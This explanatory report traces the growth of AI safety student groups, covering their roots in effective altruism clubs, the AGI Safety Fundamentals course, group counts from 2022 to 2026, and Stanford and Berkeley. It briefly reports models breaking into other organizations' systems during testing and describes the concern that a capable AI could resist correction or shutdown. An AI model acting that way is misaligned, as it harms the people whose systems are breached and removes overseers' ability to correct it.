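# The spread of AI safety student groups across universities in the US, UK and Europe

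## What AI safety student groups are and how they grew out of effective altruism clubs

An AI safety student group is a university club whose stated focus is the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It introduces students to the arguments that such systems could do great harm, and helps those who are convinced move towards jobs in research or policy. Organizers call this field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on AI safety. Not every group is registered. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they left their club at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver unregistered to avoid red tape, and then struggled to find rooms.

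Most of these groups date from 2022 or later, and many began inside campus clubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. A guide for organizers, *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), put the worldwide number at about 70.

Not every AI club is an AI safety group. *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* (Yale Daily News, 2025) describes three clubs at Yale. One focuses on the long-term risks of AI, another on technical projects that students choose themselves, and a third on ethics and governance. The first clearly fits the definition, the second does not, and the third might, depending on how much of its programme concerns advanced systems.

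### A group's year

Groups start the academic year by recruiting. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, scheduled an interest meeting with free dinner for 26 August 2026 and set 6 September as the deadline for its two introductory programmes. Groups advertise on departmental mailing lists, at club fairs and through other societies, and they attract far more people in autumn than in spring. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received 244 applications in autumn 2025 and 115 the following spring. In Vancouver, Lucy and Josh received 58 applications for their technical programme in the first term and 26 in the second.

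These students usually apply for an introductory fellowship, which is a reading group that meets weekly for about six to ten weeks, in small cohorts with a facilitator who leads the discussion. Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes Georgia Tech's 2024–25 fellowship, which ran for six weeks with ninety-minute meetings and six to eight students in each cohort. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs an eight-week fellowship every semester and again in summer, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* page. Some groups set readings for students to do at home. Others have found that many students don't do them, so they print the readings and give students time to read them in the meeting, often over dinner.

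Most participants go no further than the fellowship. Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than one fellow in five became an engaged member, although more than nine in ten of their organizers and engaged members had come in through the fellowship. For those who stay, activities are less structured and vary more between campuses. In 2025–26 the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative ran eight speaker events, a graduate reading group, and research projects, some with professors and some with senior members as mentors. It also took promising members to Washington and to a conference in Berkeley. Some groups hold retreats where students spend time with working researchers. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) lists guests from OpenAI and Anthropic at two of them. Others run programming courses for members who want to do machine learning research but lack the engineering skills.

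### The concern, and two kinds of work on it

The fears behind these groups fall into two broad classes, which Alex Veiga of the Associated Press described in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). One is that an AI system will improve itself until humans can't control it. The other is that a hostile state or a criminal will use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as by releasing an engineered disease.

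The second needs little explanation. The first rests on how developers make these systems. They train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and the measure may differ from what they wanted. For example, a video recommender that learns to keep people watching may end up promoting extreme material because it holds attention. When a system is weak, people can notice the error and correct it. The worry is that a system more capable than its overseers might pursue a wrong aim and resist correction, since acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any aim.

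The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, though some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails. Experts disagree about how and when a catastrophe might happen. Veiga said no one knows whether it is reasonable to expect one at all.

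Students in the groups also worry about different things. The team in Vancouver had concerns ranging from extinction to autonomous weapons to deepfakes, and welcomed members with any of them. Lucy and Josh found that members most concerned with extinction were then consistently outnumbered, mostly by people who wanted to talk about present-day harms.

Groups divide their activity into technical and governance work. Technical work is research and engineering to make AI systems safe, and training for that work. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer syllabus of MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), includes technical topics such as interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a neural network), methods for supervising systems that are hard for people to check, and tests for deceptive behaviour. Governance work, which many groups call policy, is research, advice and advocacy on laws, policies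 and institutions. The same syllabus covers legal liability for harm, control over computing power, and American export restrictions on China.

Technical and policy work suit different students, since the first calls for programming and mathematics and the second for law, politics or economics. Some groups therefore run parallel programmes. In England, NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* page has a separate curriculum for each, and BAISC's *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group* page lists core, technical and policy reading groups. The two areas overlap, since testing for dangerous capabilities takes engineering to design the test and policy to decide who must run it.

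### AGI Safety Fundamentals

One course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, influenced nearly all of these fellowships. It began at the University of Cambridge, where Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student, wrote the curriculum and Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge ran the programme. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

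In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that discussed papers. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not return, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. Ngo offered to put together a structured introduction. Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried the first version between January and March 2021. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the second round, held online that summer, but more than 250 arrived. The organizers admitted 168 people and recruited 28 facilitators.

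By late 2021 the course had taken the form that student groups copied. Each week, cohorts of four to six participants did about two hours of reading and then met with a facilitator for an hour and a half. Organizers grouped participants by technical knowledge. An optional opening session taught the basics of machine learning. In the first three weeks, participants then studied the case for concern: what AGI might be and when it might arrive, how a system could acquire goals that nobody intended, and how that could end in disaster.

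MIT's 2026 syllabus still includes two terms from the second week, outer alignment and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment is the problem that a system may learn some other goal even when the reward is right, because pursuing that goal also earned the reward in training.

Weeks four and five covered proposed solutions, including training systems on human examples and judgements, and breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to evaluate. Week six covered interpretability and the more mathematical approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and week seven covered governance. Participants could then spend several more weeks on their own project. A companion programme, the *AI Governance Course*, followed in late 2021, with eight weeks of readings and discussion and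 a final project.

Some people already in the field doubted that the course was needed, because they thought anyone serious could find the papers alone, as they had. Others feared that it would draw attention to AGI and encourage students to build it. A former participant complained that the required readings for the second week nearly took for granted that an AGI would pursue large-scale goals, which is a disputed point. Ngo agreed and swapped in a reading that addressed the question.

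Student founders benefited most from having the readings chosen for them. The usual advice to beginners in 2020 was to read through an online forum for alignment research and talk to researchers. This was slow and gave a second-year undergraduate no way to tell an important paper from a half-finished idea. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to write its own teaching material and failed. Ngo wrote little new material. He selected and ordered existing papers, essays and videos, and supplied exercises and discussion prompts. Facilitators also had a guide to running each session. With these materials, a founder needed only an application form, some publicity, a room, and a few people who had done the readings in advance. A student without time for that could advertise the online version on campus, which took perhaps a couple of hours.

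Ninell, who received funding to run the course as a summer reading group in Berkeley, had to take on a participant as a second organizer because people kept joining. Even well-placed groups relied on the course. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the organizers had doctoral students and professional researchers as facilitators, but that a curriculum of their own would probably still have been significantly worse. The Harvard team had begun by choosing its own readings each week, and its founders doubted that this would have worked without leaders who already knew the field. A ready-made course let a group start before it had many knowledgeable facilitators, though it still needed some.

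### Inside the effective altruism clubs

In early 2022, about sixteen university groups ran a substantial AI safety programme, and all but a handful were EA clubs. Georgia Tech's EA club, then less than a year old, took 33 people through AGI Safety Fundamentals between February and April, and about 30 of them had no previous contact with the club. Imperial College London's EA club held a weekly paper discussion for 10 to 20 people, mainly master's and doctoral students in computing, and gave away more than a hundred books. Very few clubs offered anything on governance.

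The exceptions included the OxAI Safety Hub at Oxford, AI Safety at MIT, and a group at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. Students at Harvard started the Harvard AI Safety Team in the same period, after a semester of outreach on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Organizers had handed out books and hosted weekly dinners. They then wrote individually to people they knew were interested, and nearly all of them joined. The founders gave much of the credit to the earlier outreach, so even a group with its own name and a research focus had started with recruits others had found. According to a Georgia Tech news item, Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative there in 2022. Many later groups, including Stanford's, spun directly out of EA clubs.

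Organizers wanted a separate name partly because "effective altruism" didn't suggest AI to the average computer science student, and partly because an AI safety club could include people who were interested in the technical problem but not the wider movement. Some also worried that the safety groups would inherit EA's reputation, although in *AI Safety University Organizing*, organizers disagreed about how much distance to keep from EA.

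### The organizations around the groups

Five organizations have funded, advised or supplied many of the groups:

- Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker and the groups' largest funder, changed its name in November 2025 and is now Coefficient Giving (2025).
- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and an online forum and supports hundreds of local EA groups, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is CEA?* sets out.
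- BlueDot Impact is the nonprofit that the team behind AGI Safety Fundamentals founded in 2022 to run the course, which later became AI Safety Fundamentals.
- Kairos, a nonprofit that dates from mid-2024, gives organizers money and mentoring through a programme it calls Pathfinder.
- The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supports students in the Boston area, and Kuhan, Trevor and colleagues, in *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, named the Harvard and MIT groups as part of its work from the start.

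### Who wrote the evidence

Most of what is publicly known about the groups comes from people who run or fund them. Organizers post founding plans and end-of-year retrospectives, written largely for other organizers, on forums that people in EA and AI safety read. They have also voted on one another's claims about what works. Groups publish syllabuses, and programmes survey their own participants. Funders keep grant records. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024), for instance, lists $1.17 million for the Harvard and MIT groups. Counts of groups tend to come from people trying to start more of them. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, calculated how many leading American universities lack a group as part of an appeal for new founders. The rest comes from student newspapers, a few other journalists and some academic researchers.

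Organizers and funders know things outsiders can't, and they are often frank. Lucy and Josh, for example, reported that their programme seemed to have changed participants' career plans very little, contrary to their hopes. But their group had survived its first year and was passing to successors. Students whose group has collapsed have less reason to write a retrospective, so the published record probably under-represents failed groups.

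## How many groups there are: counts from 2022 to 2026

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety student groups, so the published totals come from people who needed a number for some other purpose. An organizer counted the groups in 2022 to encourage others to start more. The Washington Post gave a figure in a July 2023 article, which the Anchorage Daily News also carried. The organizers' guide *AI Safety University Organizing* and Kairos' job advertisement *Founding Generalist* gave the next two. Chin and Rodskog (2026) gave the most recent in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, the post announcing the AI Safety Seeding Initiative.

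| Date | Source | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | An organizer | 16 | University groups worldwide with significant AI safety activity, including EA clubs |
| November 2022 | The same organizer | About 30 | The same |
| July 2023 | Washington Post | About 20 campuses | Groups that had appeared in the US and Europe in the previous year and a half |
| October 2024 | *AI Safety University Organizing* | About 70 | AI safety university groups worldwide, with no definition |
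| October 2025 | Kairos | Nearly 100 | A "global network" of AI safety university groups, with no definition |
| July 2026 | Chin and Rodskog | 37 | Universities in the American top 100 that have a group |

The number of groups clearly grew greatly over these four years, but the rows differ in what they count and where, so only the first two can be compared directly.

### The list behind the 2022 figure

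The organizer who produced the first two figures counted any university group with significant AI safety activity, such as a programme similar to AGI Safety Fundamentals, so an EA club that ran one was included. The same organizer put the number of EA university groups worldwide at more than 80, which suggests that at most one in five had significant AI safety activity.

The organizer listed every group they knew of and apologized to any that were missing. The list has 17 entries, not 16, even though MIT's EA club and its AI safety club share one. Eleven are in the United States, five in England, one in Montreal and none in continental Europe.

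Only three of the entries, for Oxford, MIT and Mila, include a group with AI safety in its name. The Harvard AI Safety Team would make a fourth, but the list puts Harvard under its EA clubs. So if only dedicated AI safety clubs count, the total for spring 2022 is three or four. This explains why the 2024 guide describes growth from "nearly zero" within a few years, even though an earlier count found 16.

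In November 2022 the organizer added a note putting the total at about 30, without naming the new groups. The count had nearly doubled in roughly half a year, which is the best evidence of fast early growth because the same person counted both times using the same definition. Some of the added groups may have already existed without the organizer knowing about them. The original list included a request to report omissions and a form for people who wanted help starting something at their own university.

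### Why thirty became twenty

The July 2023 count is a third lower than the November 2022 count, but there is no sign that a third of the groups closed. The Washington Post counted only US and European campuses where AI safety groups had "cropped up" since about the start of 2022. An EA club that had existed for years and had added a reading group on AI counted toward the organizer's 30, but it was not a new AI safety group. The organizer also counted Montreal, which was outside the newspaper's area.

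The two definitions count the clubs at Georgia Tech differently. The university was on the 2022 list because of its EA club, and the newspaper named it among its 20 or so campuses after the separate AI Safety Initiative had started. The new club adds one to the total under the newspaper's definition but none under the organizer's, assuming that the two clubs would have shared an entry as MIT's did. If an EA club dropped its AI reading group, the organizer's total would fall by one and the newspaper's would stay the same.

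The newspaper article also refers to "dozens" of AI safety clubs across the United States that Open Philanthropy had helped to support in the past year. This is hard to reconcile with its figure of about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe together, unless "dozens" includes older clubs or uses a looser definition of an AI safety club. The article does not explain the difference. Covarrubias (2023) also used "dozens" for the number of active AI safety groups in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, written in December 2023 while planning a support programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The word is too vague to add a point to the series, but it is evidence against a collapse in the number of groups during 2023.

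### Larger totals, looser definitions

Covarrubias and a co-author published the organizers' guide on 2 October 2024 and gave a figure of about 70 groups, without a list or a rule for inclusion. They described many of the groups as increasingly independent of EA clubs, so they were probably counting only separate AI safety clubs. If so, their definition was narrower than the one used in 2022, and actual growth was larger than the rise from 30 in November 2022 to about 70 suggests.

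Covarrubias was in a good position to know, having worked on support for AI safety groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism from February 2024 before leaving in August to form Kairos with Neav Topaz, according to *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To* (CEA Groups Team, 2024). Their first independent mentoring round took in organizers from 31 groups, on every populated continent. That is a minimum for the number of groups at the time, since some will not have applied and others may not have got in. That same autumn, the centre accepted 66 of the 85 EA university groups that applied to its own mentoring programme.

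The figure of nearly 100 is harder to interpret. In its October 2025 job advertisement, Kairos said the global network of AI safety university groups had grown from a few dozen to nearly 100, and presented this as an achievement of its first year. But one of its founders had put the total at about 70 a year earlier. Kairos may have meant only the groups it works with, in which case the network grew from the 31 groups of that first round, and the figure of nearly 100 leaves out any groups that never sought its help. Or it may have meant all groups and described the starting number loosely. The advertisement does not make clear which is meant.

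Chin and Rodskog compiled a dataset by hand and reported on 16 July 2026 that 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group. They did not name the ranking they used. They left out other countries because, as Chin told a commenter, the team was small and knew American campuses best. Their 37 and the previous autumn's "nearly 100" count different things, so the difference between them is again not evidence of a decline.

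Chin and Rodskog's count is, however, the only recent one that compares the number of groups with the number of universities that could have one. After four years of growth, nearly two thirds of the leading American universities still had no group. Even within the top 30, the universities without one had about 200,000 students in total. The 36 schools that Chin and Rodskog marked as priorities include Duke, Johns Hopkins and Vanderbilt, as well as small colleges such as Grinnell and Bowdoin.

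### The United States, Britain and continental Europe in March 2026

None of these totals is broken down by region. The best source for a regional breakdown is *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory on AISafety.com last updated on 30 March 2026. It also lists online forums, shared offices, national networks and protest movements, so the count here includes only entries that the directory describes as mainly focused on AI safety, links to a particular university and does not mark as inactive. There are 57 such groups in the three regions. The directory does not define its activity labels.

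| Region | Groups | Very active | Active | Semi-active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 14 | 22 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continental Europe | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Yale has two of the American groups, so the directory covers 37 American universities. Chin and Rodskog also counted 37, but this is a coincidence, because the two lists differ. The directory includes Berea College, Minerva University and Sonoma State, which few people would place in a national top 100. It also includes the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, which Chin and Rodskog list as lacking a group.

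The four British groups are at Oxford, Cambridge, Durham and Edinburgh. The 2022 list had five British entries, but four of those were EA clubs, so this apparent decline also comes from how groups are defined. Cambridge is a borderline case because its hub is a network of students and professionals rather than a student club.

Continental Europe has changed most, from no entries in 2022 to 15. Six are in the Netherlands (Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Nijmegen, Tilburg and Utrecht), three in Germany, two in Switzerland, and one each in Sweden, Norway, Spain and Italy. The rule probably undercounts this region more than the others, because many European groups are organized around a city or country rather than a university. It excludes groups in Eindhoven and Maastricht whose entries name no university, as well as AI Safety Hungary and AI Safety Poland, which both run courses for students.

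The same rule adds about 17 groups in the rest of the world, from Toronto and Bogotá to Hong Kong and Lagos, for a total of roughly 75. That is well short of the "nearly 100" of the previous October. Kairos may have been using a broader definition, but the directory also misses groups. The March edition omits the Virginia AI Security Initiative, which was recruiting in August 2026, and the group that Rodskog founded at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It also omits the student groups at Nottingham and Bristol, which would raise the British total to six. Some of these groups may have started too recently to be included.

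Others are hard to find. A commenter on *AISafety community*, a post announcing a public list of this kind, had a private list of about 40 university groups and said most had no public online presence. Eight of the 57 groups counted above have no website. Lists also go out of date. Robertson wrote in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* that the AISafety.com team had mostly made changes as it happened to learn of them, and had now scheduled regular checks of every entry. Robertson planned to check communities every three months and perhaps ask organizers for updates every six. A group that folds just after a check could therefore stay on the list for a whole term.

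### Closures and size

No published count of groups separates openings from closures. If the total rose from 70 to 100, that could mean 30 groups opened and none closed, or that 60 opened and 30 closed. Those would be very different track records for the people who fund and advise the groups.

The worldwide totals don't show when individual universities lose their groups, as New York University did. Its EA club was on the 2022 list, and the Washington Post included the university among the campuses it listed in 2023, but by July 2026 Chin and Rodskog had it among the schools without a group. Each worldwide total published in between was higher than the one before.

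It isn't always clear when a group has closed. The directory rated the University of Pennsylvania's group as semi-active in March 2026. Chin and Rodskog counted the university as having none in July, and in August a student there asked for people to revive the effort (Hazem (2026), in *Help (re)start AI safety at UPenn*). Whether Pennsylvania had a group that spring depends on how active a group must be to count. The directory marks no American student group focused mainly on AI safety as inactive, though it marks one at Uppsala in Sweden that way. American groups may rarely close, but more likely some closed groups are missing from the directory or are still listed as more active than they are.

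According to its entry, the Uppsala group became inactive because the original organizer no longer had time. Until then, any of these totals would have counted it as one group, the same as the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, which gets hundreds of applications a year.

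## Stanford and Berkeley: founding plans and later records

Gabriel Mukobi, the founder of Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), published a detailed plan for the group before its first academic year. Mukobi was then an undergraduate in computer science. The plan, *The Tree of Life* (2022), is dated 2 July 2022 on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum where it appeared.

A founding plan is good evidence of what a founder intended and why they thought a group was needed, but it can't show whether the group succeeded. Mukobi wrote that organizers had solidly tested only parts of his plan, mainly the reading groups at other universities and some ways of advising members at Stanford. He called the rest mostly educated guesses.

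### The split from Stanford Effective Altruism

During 2021–22 Stanford's EA club devoted more and more of its programme to AI. It invited AI speakers to its open Monday dinners, held retreats, and spent a weekend on eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows. In spring it ran AGI Safety Fundamentals as a reading group.

When the organizers emailed mailing lists about a dinner with an AI speaker, many students they had never met came. This was encouraging, but it also suggested that the club's usual outreach was missing people. Some of the newcomers had heard of the club's introductory EA fellowship and decided not to apply.

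The club also had difficulties with existing members. Some had read enough to believe that AI was the most pressing problem but didn't feel they had the skills or openings to do anything about it. Others said the club sometimes seemed to have no space for causes other than AI.

So in spring 2022 the organizers decided to move most of the AI activities into a separate group. The EA club could go back to comparing causes, and the new group could recruit students who might suit AI safety work but had no interest in EA. This is one organizer's account of a single year, and Mukobi gave no attendance figures. Still, the complaint from members with other interests suggests the split was meant to help both groups.

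Mukobi had been in the EA club himself. According to the Washington Post article in the Anchorage Daily News, he was concerned about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He credited much of the plan to Michael Chen of Georgia Tech's EA club and Alexander Davies of the Harvard AI Safety Team, who were trying similar ideas. He invited organizers elsewhere to copy or change any part of it.

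### The four stages of the plan

Mukobi drew the plan as a tree, with students moving up from the soil through the roots and trunk to the branches. He used the term "AI alignment" to cover governance as well as technical work, partly to distinguish the group from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, an existing research centre.

SAIA planned to recruit students from across the university by emailing lists, contacting clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and asking professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes. It had to do this very early in the term, before students filled their schedules. It would invite students to a single introductory session of about an hour, with free food and books. They would watch a talk of about twenty minutes on the risks of AI, discuss it in groups, and hear that the field needed people with many kinds of skill. To join a reading group, they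 only had to leave a name and an email address.

Students would start in the reading group, where most would take the technical version of AGI Safety Fundamentals and those better suited to policy would take the governance version. Mukobi expected many to leave at this stage because they realized they didn't want to work on AI safety. He was content with that, since such broad outreach was bound to attract people who weren't suited to it. But he wanted to avoid losing promising students who felt out of place, got bored or forgot the reading. Organizers would therefore group people with similar backgrounds and send reminders a day or two before each meeting. Participants would also write a question about the readings in a spreadsheet shared with their cohort.

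Students who finished, were still interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members and enter the pipeline, or trunk. From then on, SAIA aimed to keep as many of them as possible. Each member would have weekly to monthly one-to-one meetings with an organizer or someone already working in the field. The group's central commitment would be a weekly coworking session, where members told each other their goals and then worked on them. SAIA would also suggest useful university courses, form study groups around them, and hold invitation-only retreats and guest events. Members could begin research, policy work or new projects while still students.

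The branches were a network of former members and other professionals, who would come back as mentors and speakers and pass on job openings.

Students who had already read widely and wanted to work on AI safety could skip the earlier stages and go straight to the pipeline, as could the occasional already-motivated person suited to a non-technical role.

### Assumptions and objections

Mukobi listed seven assumptions behind the plan. Three were reasons to recruit students: AI safety is short of talented people, universities have many students who would suit it, and many of those students aren't working on it simply because nobody has introduced them to it. He also assumed that an EA club was a poor way to introduce them, since parts of EA put some suitable students off. The other three were about what happens after recruitment. Mukobi thought that career guides and regular support would help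 students who cared about the problem but lacked skills, confidence or a mentor, that one-to-one meetings were an effective way to advance a career, and that people get more done when they have promised their peers to do it.

The assumption about exposure matters most for the choice of mass outreach. If the best-suited students would find the field anyway, emailing the whole university would mostly add less suitable people. Mukobi addressed this point when answering the objection that AI safety needs a few exceptional people rather than many good ones. He argued that exceptional students were going into finance, technology and consulting without ever hearing of the field, and that wider recruitment would miss fewer of them. He acknowledged that this assumed some of them would not discover it on their own, which he thought especially likely outside technical research. He also expected the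 field to have room for more people by the time a new undergraduate finished a four-year degree.

A more serious worry was that students would learn about powerful AI from the group and then help build it. Mukobi planned to select for concern about safety before offering training, and to discuss the risks of particular jobs in one-to-one meetings. But he argued that the group would be worthwhile even if it produced as many people who advanced AI capabilities as people who worked on safety. He reasoned that an additional person could make much more difference in safety than in capabilities, where far more people already worked.

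This argument is plausible if the two numbers are about equal, but weaker if most of the students the group trains go into capabilities work. Mukobi's proposed measures of success would not have shown how many did. His main measure was the number of students who went into useful AI safety careers and would not have done so without the group. He also wanted to assess those students' skill, the group's sense of community and its reputation on campus.

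He hoped that published research, prizes and graduates with good jobs would eventually earn SAIA a reputation equal to that of Stanford's leading technical and entrepreneurial clubs. Until then, he planned to focus on students and avoid targeted outreach to professors who didn't share the group's concerns. He also wanted to bring SAIA under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative or the Center for AI Safety to benefit from their standing.

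The first of these had closer ties to EA than a new student might have realized. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Kuhan Jeyapragasan and other members of the EA club with founding the initiative, which the professors Paul Edwards and Steve Luby led. The Washington Post reported that by July 2023 the initiative was sponsoring a student AI safety club, so Mukobi seems to have got the university connection he wanted.

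### Ten hours a week

Mukobi admitted the plan looked like a lot of work. He advised newer communities against it unless they had an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers. He supported this with a rough estimate of what one organizer could do in ten hours a week, and four times that for four organizers.

| Weekly task | Hours, one organizer | Hours, four organizers | People served by four |
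|---|---|---|---|
| Two reading groups of eight | 4 | 16 | 64 fellows |
| Five half-hour one-to-one meetings | 2.5 | 10 | 20 core members |
| One event | 3.5 | 14 | Not stated |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 64 fellows and 20 core members |

The estimate covers an ordinary week in the middle of term. It leaves out the weeks beforehand, when organizers prepare publicity, plan the introductory session and sort students into cohorts, although Mukobi said most of the critical work happened then. It also leaves out applying for money, training facilitators and coordinating the organizers.

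Even in an ordinary week, the four hours for reading groups are tight. Two meetings of the usual ninety minutes take three of them, leaving one hour to book rooms, buy snacks, send reminders and prepare. The week's readings alone take longer than that. An experienced facilitator could manage this, but someone leading the course for the first time probably couldn't.

However, the estimate allows too much time for events. Four organizers running one event each would hold four a week, but the plan's central commitment was a single weekly coworking session. Holding only one event a week would free 10.5 hours, slightly more than one organizer's whole contribution, which might cover much of the missing preparation and administration.

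Core members also accumulate, which is a less obvious difficulty. Four organizers can meet at most 20 of them every week. If one fellow in five became a core member, slightly better than Georgia Tech's rate, 64 fellows would yield about 13 in the first term, and a second term would bring the total to about 26. The organizers would then have to meet some members less often or find other mentors. Mukobi planned for both possibilities. Meeting every two weeks would double the capacity to 40, and he suggested sharing the work with EA groups, hired staff or professionals in the network.

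A commenter worried that the plan might lose students who discovered the group in the middle of a term. Mukobi, posting on the forum as GabeM, proposed telling them to join the next reading group and offering them one-to-one meetings and independent reading in the meantime. Those with some background might join a cohort partway through. Stanford's terms last ten weeks, so he didn't think the wait would matter much compared with the time it takes to complete the necessary courses. The estimate doesn't include any hours for the one-to-one meetings.

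The figures of 64 and 20 are a reasonable upper limit on what four organizers could handle in a good week, not a forecast. Reaching them would require enough students to apply and all of them to stay, which Mukobi himself did not expect.

### Stanford's first year

In a note added to the top of the plan on 15 June 2023, Mukobi wrote that SAIA had just finished its first academic year, which he thought had been quite successful, and that the group had diverged significantly from some of the plans. He didn't say which plans, but reports from the time show some of the changes.

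Recruitment went much as he had planned. In September 2022 he emailed Stanford's student mailing lists about a seminar on AI safety, describing the benefits of AI that shared human values and the possibility of human extinction. He didn't mention EA. The introduction lasted 30 minutes instead of an hour and came with free bubble tea.

Unlike the reading group in the plan, the student-led seminar counted for course credit. Credit gives people a reason to attend without reminders or snacks. It also makes attendance a weaker sign of interest in AI safety, which matters because this stage was meant to find out who was interested.

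SAIA also put together its own "Intro to AI Alignment" syllabus, which Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy recommended in a comment on Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023). The founding plan's default curriculum was AGI Safety Fundamentals, though Mukobi had raised the possibility of a separate one for students who did experimental machine learning research. By spring 2023 the group was running its second set of discussions, at introductory and intermediate levels. It still gave away books as outreach, but stopped giving away Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by Bostrom surfaced in January 2023.

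About 100 students had completed the discussion programmes by the time the Washington Post article appeared in July. At the rate Mukobi estimated, four organizers would have had 128 places over two terms, so the group seems to have reached roughly the scale he had in mind. The comparison is loose because the article doesn't give the number of organizers or the number of students who started, and students who took both the introductory and intermediate programmes may be counted twice.

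It is also unclear how much of this was due to the plan. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of SAIA's first year, and public discussion of AI risk grew quickly afterwards. Mukobi made use of this in spring, after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, by emailing the mailing lists again with links to recent warnings about AI. In May he overheard students talking about AI safety in the computer science building. Some of the 100 might well have looked for a reading group without his emails.

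Neither Mukobi's note nor the newspaper article gives a number for students who changed careers because of SAIA, the outcome he cared about most. The 100 completions show that the funnel could attract people and keep them for a term, but they provide little evidence about the pipeline. Research later became more prominent. In the plan, it was something core members might do while preparing for jobs. Stanford AI Alignment's mission statement lists it as one of three aims, alongside careers and community, and on the funding site Manifund Mukobi described SAIA as a "student group and research community".

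Mukobi was by then a master's student and still led the group. By about spring 2024, he was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, leaving other students to run SAIA.

Meanwhile the university began to teach the subject. Edwards told the Washington Post that a postdoctoral fellow would soon lead a regular class on alignment in the computer science department. By autumn 2024 the department had a ten-week course, CS120. Its syllabus (Stanford, 2024) includes reward functions, interpretability, the supervision of advanced systems and technical work on AI governance. Students took weekly quizzes and did a final project worth a third of the grade. There is no evidence that SAIA brought about the course, but students could now study many of the group's technical topics with a lecturer, and SAIA's seminar was no longer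 the obvious place to go for credit.

### Berkeley's group

The origins of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) are much harder to trace. Its forum profile, its list of projects for autumn 2024 and Good Ventures' record of a $227,000 grant for the group do not include a founding date or the founders' names. On the forum, the group is called the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative. BASIS was active by autumn 2024 and was probably founded earlier, since it was already recruiting for a separate track of research projects.

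That profile describes a community of Berkeley students interested in robust, interpretable and safe machine learning, with a research programme and a course in DeCal, Berkeley's system of courses that students design and teach. Both universities gave students a way to teach AI safety within the official timetable, before or alongside anything that professors offered. SAIA's mission statement is about making transformative AI go well, whereas the Berkeley profile uses the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning research, so a student who had never heard the arguments about catastrophe could take the group for a technical club.

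The research programme also relied on people outside the group. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) listed five projects meant to give students a taste of machine learning safety research. Students applied to particular projects, and BASIS decided which applications to pass on to the mentors, who chose whom to work with and could ask for an interview. BASIS planned to send each student's applications to no more than about two mentors. It told students to apply only if they could meet the time requirement, generally at least eight to ten hours a week.

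Berkeley used organizers' time differently from Mukobi's plan. In his plan, students did research after they had finished a reading group and organizers had judged them promising, and organizers did much of the advising. At Berkeley, mentors set the direction and made the final selection, so organizers mainly had to find mentors and screen applications. But students had to commit a lot of time. One participant would spend about as many hours a week on a project as Mukobi expected from an organizer running two reading groups, five meetings and an event.

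The project list is also a plan, written at the start of the semester, so it doesn't show whether all five projects found students or whether any produced a paper. In autumn 2025 BASIS prepared a policy fellowship with a syllabus adapted from the Harvard group's. This shows that BASIS was still active and had moved beyond technical work, but not how many people took part.

By then, Berkeley students had other ways to learn about AI safety. The statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wes Holliday organize Berkeley AI Risk, which holds talks and a reading group. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) describes a graduate reading group that the two ran with a doctoral student in spring 2026. Members read one or two papers a week and took turns presenting them. A limited number could earn credit by attending regularly and completing a group project. The graduate reading group was separate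 from BASIS, so it should not count as part of the student group's growth.

### Research organizations nearby

Berkeley is home to several AI safety organizations, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group, and Constellation, which runs a shared office for people in the field. Their presence probably makes some difference to students there. It could most easily explain BASIS's outside mentors, since researchers who work in the same city can meet project teams in person. But no organizer or mentor has said, in any available account, that they found each other because they were nearby.

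In 2023, Mukobi thought Stanford lagged behind Berkeley despite Stanford's links with Silicon Valley. He attributed this to the younger Berkeley faculty who researched alignment, an advantage of the university rather than of the nonprofits around it. His later move to Berkeley fits this explanation, since his doctoral advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, were both on its faculty.

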